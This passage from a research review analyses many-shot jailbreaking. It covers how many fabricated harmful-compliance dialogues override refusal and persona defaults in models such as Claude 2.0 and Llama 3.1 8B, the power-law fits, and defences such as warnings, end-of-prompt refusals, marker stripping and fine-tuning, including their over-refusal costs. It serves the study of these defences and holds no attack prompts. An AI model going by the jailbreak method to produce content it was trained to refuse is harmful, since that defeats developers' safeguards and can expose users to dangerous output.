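| Gemma-4 31B, colour | 82.5 | 82.5 | 91.7 | 92.8 |

Blocking the expectation tokens beat both the unchanged model and the random control on all five tasks. For Qwen3-VL on counting, it recovered 14.2 of the 22.3 points that demonstrations gained. This is good evidence that the tokens contribute to the errors. The evidence that demonstrations work by reducing this effect is weaker, because it rests on the accompanying shift in attention. When the demonstrations were kept, blocking the tokens for the visible evidence lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 30.1 points on the three tasks tested.

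The content of the examples matters more than the length they add to the prompt. Qwen3-VL 32B scored about 4 to 5 points lower with blank images in the examples than with no examples at all. Examples of counting plain shapes raised its leg-counting accuracy to 43.5%, about halfway to the result with animal pictures, while examples of naming the colours of shapes lowered it to 20.2%.

Demonstrations did not give the models an ability they lacked. They helped at some numbers and hurt at others when the models counted between 8 and 16 plain shapes, a task where no expectation interferes. Some small models also got much worse with examples. Qwen3.5 4B named simple shapes perfectly without demonstrations but averaged 49.8% with 16, with a standard deviation of 47 points between sets of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues suggest that long prompts may cause such declines, as 16 or 32 demonstrations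 can exceed 100,000 tokens. But at Qwen3-VL's rate of 256 tokens per image, 32 images take only about 8,000 tokens, so length may not be the whole explanation.

### How many demonstrations displaced a harmless default

The table compares tests in which the examples conflicted with something harmless the model had learned in training. Most of the numbers show how many examples researchers supplied, not the smallest number that would have worked.

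| Study | Default and model | Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* | Film-review labels, Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 52.6% of answers matched the flipped labels |
| *From Introspection to Best Practices* | Yes-or-no answers about images, small models | 8, chosen for similar text | Most answers flipped |
| Wang and colleagues | Expected number of legs, Gemma-4 31B | 16 | Correct answers rose from 21.3% to 70.1% |
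| Wang and colleagues | Expected number of legs, Qwen3-VL 32B | 16 | Correct answers rose from 4.2% to 35.8% |
| Wei and colleagues | Labels in six tasks, text-davinci-002 | 32 | Ordinary accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% |
| Kossen and colleagues | Film-review labels, LLaMa-2 70B | Up to 140 | Within 2 points of accuracy with ordinary labels |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Financial sentiment labels | Substantially more than for personas | Model adopted the flipped labels |
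| Agarwal and colleagues | Financial sentiment labels, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Many-shot prompts | Accuracy approached that with ordinary labels |

Eight to 32 demonstrations were enough to change most answers in several of these tests. The image tests may need few because the demonstrations only have to get the model to rely on the picture, which the stronger models can already read, instead of on what it learned about the animal in training. They don't have to teach it a new meaning for a word.

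The higher figures partly reflect a stricter standard. It takes more demonstrations to match the accuracy reached with ordinary labels than to override the default in just over half of answers, so 140 demonstrations in one study and 32 in another could fit the same curve of performance against number of demonstrations.

The financial labels may also be an inherently harder case. A model can follow a flip of two labels by reversing its usual answer, but when three or four labels are rotated, it has to learn a separate substitution for each. That would help explain why LLaMa-2 70B did far better with flipped film reviews than with rotated news topics, and why eight examples moved Llama 3.1 8B to even odds on reviews but not on news.

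## The power law found in many-shot jailbreaking, 2024

Refusals and the assistant persona, unlike the usual meaning of a label, are defaults that developers deliberately train into a model and want to hold. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) measured how many demonstrations it takes to override these defaults. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Each prompt contained a series of invented exchanges in which an assistant did what the tested model was trained not to do, followed by a new question.

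According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a shorter account for general readers, the company briefed other developers before publishing and had already added defences to its own systems.

### Shot counts for the 2023 models

The main tests used Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic, and covered three kinds of default. One dataset contained harmful requests in four categories. Another contained Yes-or-No questions about traits such as psychopathy, much like the persona questions that Bigelow and colleagues later used. The third contained 568 ordinary questions, and the examples showed an assistant insulting the person asking.

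Anil and colleagues sampled responses to the harmful requests and used a classifier to label each one as a refusal or not. The classifier agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test responses. The table gives the percentage of Claude 2.0's responses that were harmful.

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated content |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
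| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The paper summarizes its results as no effect at 5 shots and a consistent effect at 256, but "consistent" here still allows for many refusals. At 205 shots, the largest number in the table, the model refused more than a quarter of the requests in every category and most of the requests in one.

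Discrimination reached even odds somewhere between 64 and 128 demonstrations, and regulated content between 128 and 205. Violent or hateful requests had not reached even odds by 205. Deception was at 51.2% with 128 demonstrations, which is too close to 50% to be sure it had reached even odds. The percentages are all multiples of 1/256, so each presumably comes from 256 responses, which makes the standard error about 3 points near 50%.

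Anil and colleagues tried prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens on the harmful requests, and the rate of harmful responses was still rising at that length. If those prompts held 256 demonstrations, each one averaged about 270 tokens.

The other two defaults took fewer demonstrations to override. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half its responses after about 8 demonstrations, and in more than 90% after 256. On the personality questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough to override the default in all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B). With enough demonstrations, each gave the unwanted answer close to 100% of the time. Llama 2 could be included only because the questions are short enough to fit many demonstrations in its 4,096-token context window.

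The crossover point for a single model therefore ranged from about 8 demonstrations to more than 205, depending on the default. The reason may be that developers train models more heavily to refuse dangerous requests than to avoid rudeness, though the paper doesn't test this.

A separate part of the team repeated the experiment with its own code and 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. At 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 31%, compared with an average of 46% across the four categories above. Some gap is unsurprising because the requests and the judge were both different, but it is also a reason not to treat 128, or any other count, as a fixed property of the model.

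### The formula

With 4 demonstrations, the response rates in the table are all 0 or 0.4%, which is too small to show a trend. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the NLL of harmful responses that they had chosen in advance, and averaged it over many questions. The average fell along a power law:

```
NLL = C·n^(−α) + K
```

Here n is the number of demonstrations. K is the value the NLL approaches as n grows without limit, and C is how far the NLL is above K with one demonstration. The exponent α sets how fast further demonstrations lower the NLL.

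When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α·log n. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, with intercept log C and slope −α. Each doubling of n then multiplies the NLL by 2^(−α). If α is 0.5, going from 10 to 20 demonstrations lowers the NLL by 29%, and so does going from 100 to 200. Each added demonstration therefore lowers the NLL by less than the one before, but the NLL keeps falling. When K is above zero, the line bends and levels off.

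To find how many demonstrations bring the NLL down to a target L, set K to zero and solve for n:

```
L = C·n^(−α)
n = (C/L)^(1/α)
```

The number of demonstrations needed is very sensitive to both C and α because 1/α is an exponent. Doubling C multiplies that number by 2^(1/α), which is 4 if α = 0.5 and 16 if α = 0.25. The next table applies the formula to a one-word answer, for which an NLL of 0.69 means even odds. The values of C and α are illustrative and do not come from any model.

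| C | α | Demonstrations needed to reach an NLL of 0.69 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.5 | 33 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 133 |
| 4 | 0.25 | about 1,100 |
| 8 | 0.25 | about 17,700 |

A defence that only raises C therefore increases the number of examples a jailbreak needs, by an amount that depends on α, but does not prevent it. This is why Anil and colleagues were concerned to find that post-training mostly raised C and left α unchanged.

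The floor, K, matters just as much. When it is above zero, the formula becomes n = (C/(L − K))^(1/α). In the first row of the table, a floor of 0.3 would raise the count from 33 to just over 100. A floor of 0.8 is above the target, so no number of demonstrations would reach it.

The formula divides by zero at n = 0, so it can't give the strength of a default before any demonstration. Anil and colleagues also tried a bounded version, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is another fitted constant. This version equals C + K at n = 0, and it fit the personality curves well even at small n. They acknowledge that it may fit better simply because it has an extra parameter.

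### Harmless tasks, model size and dialogue labels

Anil and colleagues also tested the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 on six question-answering datasets unrelated to safety, including TriviaQA. The NLL of the correct answers again fell as a power law in the number of examples. They see this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to an unwanted behaviour. If so, it may be hard to block many-shot jailbreaking without damaging in-context learning.

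The shared power-law shape may indicate a connection, but many unrelated processes follow power laws. The law isn't specific to overriding a default, since the NLL also falls in a trivia test, where the examples and the training favour the same answer.

The researchers compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. On the insults, the larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given NLL. In the illustrative table, raising the exponent α from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the number needed from about 1,100 to 33. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that larger PaLM models followed flipped labels more readily than smaller ones.

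The pattern doesn't hold on every task. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on the GSM8K mathematics problems, an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters fitted a different formula:

```
NLL = C_n·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)
```

N is the number of parameters in the model. The first term depends only on the demonstrations and the second only on the model's size, so the second takes the place of K. Since α_n is the same for every size, a larger model has a lower NLL throughout but doesn't learn faster from examples. The formula failed on the psychopathy questions, and the paper doesn't explain why size should affect the exponent on some tasks and only the second term on others. Anthropic is right to say only that the jailbreak is "often" more effective on larger models.

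Prompts for an assistant model normally label each speaker in the format used in post-training. When Anil and colleagues changed these labels in the insults test, the intercept changed substantially but the slope hardly did. One reading is that the strength of the default depends partly on whether the prompt looks like post-training conversations, while the speed of learning depends on the examples themselves. A shot count measured in one format may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model and questions.

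### Induction heads as a possible mechanism

Anil and colleagues suggest that the power law may come from induction heads. Transformers, the type of network behind these models, contain many attention heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and carries forward whatever came next. This lets the model continue a pattern that appears only in the prompt.

The paper's appendix shows how such a mechanism could produce a power law. In a simplified model, the information from each demonstration collects at its last token. A single attention head averages this information over all n demonstrations, and the rest of the network uses the average to answer the new question.

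The average of n randomly chosen demonstrations differs from its long-run value by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. These deviations average to zero, so they have no first-order effect on the expected result. The remaining effect depends on the square of the deviation, which shrinks as 1/n. The expected probability of the demonstrated response therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1, and so does the NLL if the limiting probability isn't zero.

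A second mechanism gives the same exponent. An attention head always gives some of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. As the number of demonstrations n grows, that share and its influence on the answer both shrink roughly as 1/n.

This explanation shows why a power law might arise, but both routes give an exponent of 1 for every model, whereas the measured exponents differed with model size. The simplified model would need an addition to account for that difference. The paper leaves testing in real models to future work, so the link between induction heads and many-shot jailbreaking remains a hypothesis.

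### Problems with reading and extrapolating the curve

The formula predicts the NLL of particular responses, and a fixed wording can stay very unlikely even when the model complies. Anil and colleagues summed the NLL over every token of each response. For the harmful requests, the plotted sums are roughly 400 to 560 with 1 to 64 demonstrations. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability with more than 170 zeros after the decimal point. Yet with 64 demonstrations, 14 to 37% of Claude 2.0's sampled responses were harmful.

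The target of 0.69 in the worked example is therefore meaningful only for one-word answers, such as those to the personality questions. For longer responses, finding the NLL that corresponds to a 50% response rate would require sampling, and that value would change with the length of the response. For the same reason, a high K for a long response doesn't necessarily mean that the model still refuses.

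Some of the fall in NLL may also come from the model learning the style of the responses. In most of the experiments, the scored responses came from the same collection as the demonstrations. As a model reads more demonstrations, it can pick up their typical length, tone and layout, which makes another response from the collection more likely even if the model is no more willing to comply. NLL fell on harmless tasks too, where there is no refusal to overcome, which suggests that this kind of learning is enough to produce a falling curve.

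A few questions on which the model has not switched to the demonstrated answer can also keep the average NLL high long after it has switched on most of the others. Suppose a model gives the demonstrated one-word answer a probability of 0.9 on nine questions out of ten and 0.0001 on the tenth. The average NLL is about 1.02, the same as if every answer had a probability of 0.36. On the curve, the model seems not to have reached even odds, although it has switched on 90% of the questions.

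Extrapolation is riskier still, because over a limited range a straight line looks much like one that has just begun to bend. A good fit over a few hundred demonstrations therefore doesn't establish whether K is zero. The paper also gives no error bars. The researchers chose to use their compute on more datasets rather than on more precise results for a few. To reduce noise, they measured the NLL at different numbers of demonstrations on largely the same questions and answers. This is sensible when compute is limited, but it means the points on each curve aren't independent, and their smoothness makes the fit look more certain than it is.

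Arora and colleagues later tested how well the power law forecasts, using small models they had trained on artificial data. Its average error was 0.027 when it was fitted to whole curves. When it was fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, its error on the rest was 0.062. The bounded version fitted the whole curves very slightly better, but its forecasting error was much higher, at 0.114. On real models, other formulas fitted about as well as the power law, so the fit alone isn't enough to show that the power law is the right one.

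They also found that many real models got worse near the end of their context windows, so they left out the last 10% of each window. A power law can't describe this reversal because it can only fall or level off.

The shot counts are also dated, because all five models come from 2023 and developers have since changed their training and defences. The form of the curve may well hold for newer models, but researchers have to measure C, α and K again for each one.

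### Replications since 2024

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same power-law relationship in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model. They used three sets of harmful requests and the insults from the original study, and measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) at every even number of demonstrations from 0 to 48. The replication isn't fully independent, because Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper.

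They also generated a response to each of 100 questions per set and had two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judge whether each response was appropriate. The table gives the percentage judged inappropriate, or a range where the judges differed.

| Test set | No demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 48 demonstrations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests, first set | 5–8 | 4–7 | 44–46 |
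| Harmful requests, second set | 1 | 6–7 | 29 |
| Harmful requests, third set | 1–2 | 3 | 21–22 (28 demonstrations) |
| Insults | 2 | 42 | 96–97 |

Llama 3.1 8B had close to a 50% chance of producing the insults after 4 demonstrations, which agrees well with the figure of about 8 for Claude 2.0. It did not reach 50% on any of the three sets of harmful requests. As in the original study, insults were far easier to elicit than harmful help, even though Llama 3.1 8B came from a different developer and was probably much smaller than Claude 2.0.

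The response rates and the fitted curve again moved very differently, with an almost flat line for the insults even though the share of insulting responses rose from 2% to more than 95%. Ackerman and Panickssery averaged the NLL over the tokens in each response instead of summing it. If all the responses have the same length, averaging divides both C and K by that length and leaves α unchanged, so it can't explain a flat line. More likely, a small fall in the average NLL per token hides a large change in a few tokens, such as the opening words that determine whether a response is polite or rude.

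The two papers report different effects from changing the dialogue labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the standard labels made the slope shallower for all three sets of harmful requests, but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that such a small model has trouble following unfamiliar labels, which would explain why the slope did not change in Claude 2.0. They also dispute the finding that training does not change the slope.

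Their prompts stopped at 48 demonstrations because their context window was 8,192 tokens, and they acknowledge that the slope might change with more demonstrations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They found that success rates did not rise steadily and depended more on the length of the prompt than on the number of demonstrations. The study measured success rates rather than NLL, so it doesn't directly contradict the fitted curves. But it makes it less certain, at least for these models, that a falling NLL can be used to predict how many demonstrations an attack needs.

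Bigelow and colleagues nevertheless adopt the power law as a starting point. They cite two further studies that observed one, and they include it in their own account by giving each additional demonstration less weight than the one before.

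## Attempts to make trained defaults hold, 2024 to 2026

Under the power law, a defence that only raises C delays an override, while one that brings the exponent α close to zero or raises the floor K far enough would prevent it. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that training raised only C, the curve's starting point. In a smaller 2025 study, the curve also flattened, at least up to 48 demonstrations.

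### Ordinary post-training

Anil and colleagues first fitted the curve at several points during ordinary post-training, covering both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They used the insults test for both stages and added the deception requests for reinforcement learning. As training went on, the NLL of the unwanted responses rose, but additional demonstrations still lowered it about as fast as before.

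The paper's text says that training increases the intercept, but the caption of the relevant plot says that training decreases it. The text is right if the intercept refers to negative log-likelihood, since a stronger default makes the curve start higher. The caption probably refers to a decrease in probability, because it also says that training makes harmful behaviour less probable without demonstrations.

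Reinforcement learning can also change how strongly a model concentrates its probability on its most likely tokens. That could raise the NLL of an unlikely response without making the model more likely to refuse. To check this, Anil and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.7 to 1.9 on the insults test. Higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly. The best setting, 1.3, lowered the NLL by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it, so most of the rise seems to be a real change in the default.

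Whether a higher intercept is enough depends on the exponent and the context window. In the earlier illustrative table, doubling C raises the number of demonstrations needed to 133 if α is 0.5 and to about 17,700 if α is 0.25. At 270 tokens each, 133 demonstrations would fit in a million-token window but 17,700 would not, so doubling C would be enough only if α is 0.25. Anil and colleagues accepted that raising the intercept might protect models with limited windows but doubted it would work in the long term. Windows have since grown, so an intercept that was high enough in 2024 may no longer be.

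### Training on many-shot prompts

Ordinary post-training may fail to change the exponent because it contains few many-shot prompts, so Anil and colleagues trained models directly on such prompts, with up to 10 demonstrations in each.

In the supervised version, the example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, which gave eight combinations. The target response was always harmless. The researchers trained on up to about 1.07 billion tokens and tested the model with 1 to 30 demonstrations. The intercept for harmful responses rose as training continued, but the exponent hardly changed.

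Training could remove the effect of demonstrations only when they showed the behavior it taught. After enough training, adding more harmless demonstrations no longer made a harmless response more likely, because the model had already learned to respond that way.

The reinforcement learning experiment used a smaller version of Claude 2.0 and replaced the harmlessness part of its usual training prompts with many-shot prompts. A second model scored the responses and penalized harmful ones. Over 200 training steps, the intercept again rose and the exponent stayed about the same. Raising the share of many-shot prompts to as much as half of all training prompts made no qualitative difference. The floor, K, did not shift significantly in any of the training experiments.

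Anil and colleagues concluded that this kind of training can't protect a model against arbitrarily long prompts. That is a reasonable reading of the curves, but for the supervised run it extrapolates from at most 30 demonstrations. A floor that only appears after several hundred demonstrations would be very hard to detect in that range.

The paper also reports these runs as NLL summed over long responses, and doesn't report how often the retrained models complied. The results therefore show that the default became stronger, but not how many more demonstrations would be needed to override it. The training prompts had at most 10 demonstrations, and training on longer prompts might have worked better. The paper explicitly leaves open the possibility that a different kind of training would succeed.

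### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

A developer that hosts a model can also add text to each prompt. Anil and colleagues tried this in two ways on Claude 2.0. In the first, they put 20 harmful questions, each followed by a refusal, before the user's text. In the second, they put a warning before and after the user's text that the question might be a trick and that the model was free to refuse.

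At 205 demonstrations, the refusals reduced the share of harmful responses from 61% to 54%, while the warning reduced it to 2%, or about five responses to the 256 test questions. The pattern was similar for shorter prompts. The 61% and 54% figures each have a standard error of about 3 points, so chance may account for some of the 7-point difference.

The main text says these figures are for deception requests, but the appendix says the questions came from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because in the earlier tests with 205 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses to 72.7% of deception requests but to an average of 59% across the four categories, which is much closer to 61%.

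Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warning also made the model less useful, and left that question to future work. After reading a warning about trick questions, a model might refuse more harmless requests or follow legitimate examples less closely. The 2% figure alone therefore doesn't show that the warning is a practical defence.

The comparison also doesn't show that warnings work better than examples. The refusals came only at the beginning, more than 200 demonstrations before the final question, whereas part of the warning came right after that question. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of position directly by adding a single harmful question and refusal at different points in prompts for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table combines the two studies.

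| Added text | Position | Model | Harmful responses without it (%) | Harmful responses with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 20 refusals | Start | Claude 2.0 | 61 | 54 |
| Warning | Start and end | Claude 2.0 | 61 | 2 |
| 1 refusal | Start | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| 1 refusal | Middle | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 42.5 |
| 1 refusal | End | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 4.2 |

One refusal at the end of the prompt had far more effect than one at the beginning. The second half of Anil and colleagues' warning may therefore have accounted for most of its effect, and their 20 refusals might have been much more effective at the end of the prompt.

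Chen and colleagues found that their defence had only small side effects. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can look harmful, Llama 3.1 8B refused 9.2% of questions with the added refusal and 9.0% without it. Its average score on seven tests of general and long-context ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6.

They explain the result by treating demonstrations as a temporary form of fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they tracked the internal representation of a single harmful question as they added demonstrations. With one demonstration, it lay among the representations of other harmful questions. It moved steadily towards those of harmless questions and was entirely among them by 16 demonstrations. They approximate the shift as:

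```
shift in Z ≈ −(η/N) · (sum over i of ∇Z · ∇L_i)
```

Z is the question's representation, N is the number of demonstrations, and L_i is the negative log-likelihood of the response in demonstration i. ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the model's weights, and η is the step size. Under this formula, demonstrations move the representation in the same direction as training on them would. In this account, the added refusal acts as a training step in the opposite direction.

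The measured drift is evidence that the effect builds up gradually, but the formula doesn't explain why more demonstrations have a larger effect. Dividing by N turns the sum into an average, which doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations unless η does. These models also process text from left to right, so a refusal placed after the question can't change the question's representation, only what the model computes afterwards. A simpler explanation is that the most recent example has the most influence on the response.

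A model can still mostly follow its trained default after its representation has shifted. Qwen2.5 7B's representation had moved fully to the harmless side by 16 demonstrations, but at 32 demonstrations the model gave harmful responses to only 22% of requests.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery returned to training as a way to make defaults hold, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They changed both the fine-tuning data and how the host handles a user's text.

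The host strips user input of the special markers that label each speaker, so that an invented dialogue can't pass as the model's earlier responses. The user can still write a dialogue with improvised labels, but it should influence the model less.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts of 8 to 65 demonstrations in which the assistant behaved badly until the last response, which was a refusal or a polite answer. The training adjusted the model only towards that last response. Half of these prompts used the standard markers and half used improvised labels. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number sequences to continue, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

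The next table repeats the original model's percentages of inappropriate responses on the longest prompts and sets them beside those under each defence. Ranges show where the two judges differed.

| Test set | Original model | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests, first set | 44–46 | 1 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Harmful requests, second set | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, third set | 21–22 | 0 | 4 | 0–1 |
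| Insults | 96–97 | 54–73 | 0–3 | 1–2 |

Removing the markers stopped nearly all the harmful responses, but the model still produced insults more than half the time. Fine-tuning almost eliminated both. It also worked on the second and third sets of harmful requests, which came from sources the researchers had not used in training.

They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the NLL. The slopes below are the change in that logarithm per doubling of the number of demonstrations. A negative slope means that more demonstrations make the unwanted response more likely.

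| Test set | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests, first set | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second set | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third set | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Fine-tuning made three of the four slopes flat or slightly positive but changed the intercepts much less, which is nearly the reverse of what Anil and colleagues found. With the markers already removed, fine-tuning raised the intercept from 0.05 to 0.10 on the first set and from 0.18 to 0.21 on the second, but hardly changed it on the other two.

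A flatter line could mean either a lower exponent (α) or a higher floor (K). If K rises, demonstrations can reduce a smaller share of the NLL, so the line flattens even if α stays the same. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the change to the exponent, but a straight-line fit can't distinguish the two. Either would help a developer who wants the default to hold. Neither explains a positive slope, since a power law can only fall or level off. The model had probably learned to treat a long run of bad examples as a cue to refuse.

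The first set of harmful requests is the exception, as its slope remained negative even though the fine-tuning data included examples from the same source. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would start to comply with requests in this set at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens, four times the context window they used.

That estimate is rough. It assumes that harmful responses begin when the average NLL per token falls to about 1.0, but with the markers removed, the original model was already slightly below that level at 48 demonstrations and 99% of its responses were still appropriate. The fitted lines for the fine-tuned model reach 1.0 at about 200 demonstrations with the markers removed and about 550 with them in place, so a small error in the slope would change these numbers substantially.

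### Whether ordinary in-context learning survived

Training a model to ignore examples would stop many-shot jailbreaking but also make prompts much less useful. To check whether their fine-tuning had this effect, Ackerman and Panickssery gave the original and fine-tuned models up to 64 examples of a task with no written instructions. Each example paired a string of 16 ones and zeros with a string of 16 "evens" and "odds", and the models had to work out the rule. Both did equally well.

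This is good evidence that the model could still learn a new task from its prompt. It is weaker evidence that examples could still override harmless defaults, because the model had no trained default on this task for the examples to contradict. The flipped-label test would have been more informative. If it had also become harder to get the fine-tuned model to use "positive" to mean negative, the training would have strengthened defaults in general, including ones that users may have good reason to change.

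The fine-tuned model was less likely than the original to refuse harmless requests that sounded harmful. Its average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, was 7.73, compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference well within the margin of error. But when the judges compared the two models' responses in long, friendly conversations, they preferred the original's 52 to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 20 to 23%. The fine-tuned model gave shorter explanations and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied conversations in the training data would reduce this effect.

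Other training methods have had larger side effects. Chen and colleagues tested MTSA and MUSE, two methods that fine-tune a model to stay safe over several turns of conversation. On Llama 3.1 8B, MTSA reduced the rate of harmful responses to many-shot prompts from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE reduced it to 25.0%. MUSE also raised the refusal rate on the harmless XSTest questions from 9.0% to 28.0%. Chen and colleagues were proposing a competing defence, and neither method specifically targets many-shot prompts, so training may be able to achieve better results than these.

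Ackerman and Panickssery also tried changing the model's internal activity by adding a signal to help it distinguish the user's text from its own. Every version either had too little effect to stop the unwanted responses or also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. This fits Anil and colleagues' concern that the unwanted responses arise from the same mechanism as in-context learning, though the fine-tuning results suggest that training can partly separate the two.

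### How far the 2025 result changes the 2024 conclusion

The 2025 study narrows the earlier conclusion but does not refute it. It shows that fine-tuning can flatten the curve in at least one model, so training can change the exponent or the floor. Anil and colleagues were mainly concerned with whether a default can withstand any number of demonstrations, and the study does not show that it can.

The two studies also differed in whether they tested prompts longer than those used in training. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 demonstrations and tested the supervised version on up to 30, so most of its test prompts were longer than any it had trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on up to 48. Their model may have learned to resist prompts of the lengths it had seen, and its behaviour at 500 demonstrations is unknown. They suggest that training on longer prompts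 might solve the problem if it appears. This is plausible, but the training prompts would have to get longer as context windows grow.

They attribute the difference between the studies to the improvised speaker labels in their training data, and report that without those labels the model did not generalize beyond its training set. The length of the training prompts seems at least as likely an explanation. Model size could also matter. If Llama 3.1 8B resists unfamiliar labels partly because it is too small to follow them, removing the markers might protect a larger model less.

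Kim and colleagues found that models' refusals became less consistent in very long prompts, even when the content was not harmful. Training models to resist harmful examples might not fix this.

### Evidence on newer models

Chen and colleagues also tested several models newer or larger than those in the earlier studies. They used Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier to judge whether each response was harmful. The table gives their results on many-shot prompts with requests from HarmBench, the benchmark Anil and colleagues used in their replication. The added defence is the single refusal at the end.

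| Model | Demonstrations | Harmful responses (%) | With the added refusal (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 63.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256 | 10.7 | Below 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 12.1 | Below 2.5 |

The number of demonstrations behind the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro results is uncertain. The paper's main results list 32 for every model, but in a separate test, Llama's 63.5% came with 64, and Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% with 32 to 39.5% with 256. The main results may therefore show each model's highest rate instead of its rate with 32.

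Only Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to more than half of requests. The four larger models did so for about one request in ten, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 stayed at that rate even with 256 demonstrations. In the earlier HarmBench test, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of requests with 128 demonstrations. The two tests used different examples and judges, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that defaults in some later models are harder to override.

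Low response rates may not be due to better training alone, because companies can also run filters alongside a model. An outside tester may be unable to tell whether the model or a filter stopped a response. Kim and colleagues left most commercial models out of their study because of such filters. A low rate for GPT-4o therefore shows that the service as a whole resisted the prompts, but it is weaker evidence about the model's power-law curve. Response rates alone are also not enough to determine whether a model has a higher intercept, a lower exponent or a higher floor.

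None of these models is from 2026, so the results don't give a crossover point for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The tests also cover only a small part of what current context windows allow, since 256 demonstrations of 270 tokens fill about 7% of a million-token window. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the rate was still rising with the number of demonstrations.

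## The Bayesian account of post-training as a change of prior, 2024 to 2025

The power law describes how demonstrations weaken a default but doesn't explain why. One explanation is that a model treats demonstrations as evidence about which task it is doing. On this account, post-training lowers the prior probability of an unwanted task but leaves the model able to do it, so enough demonstrations bring the behaviour back.

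### Demonstrations as evidence

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that a language model infers the concept that the examples in its prompt share. One prompt gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely continuation is "Polish", although "a physicist" would also be true. They argue that the model makes the same kind of inference in pretraining, where it has to infer what kind of document a text comes from to predict the next word. Short biographies, for example, usually go from name to nationality to occupation. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them with the first such interpretation of in-context learning.

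In simplified form, their model is:

```
p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of
                     p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)
```

The last factor is the posterior, the probability of a concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that concept. If the examples are consistently more probable under one concept than under the others, each new example reduces the others' share of the posterior probability, and the model ends up predicting from that concept alone.

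Prompts don't look like pretraining text. A biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples adds some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still approaches the best possible prediction as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the joins obscure. The proof assumes that hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical generators, produced the pretraining text, that the prompt's concept was among them, and that the model learned their output perfectly. Real text is much messier, so the proof shows how in-context learning could work but doesn't establish how it works in GPT-3.

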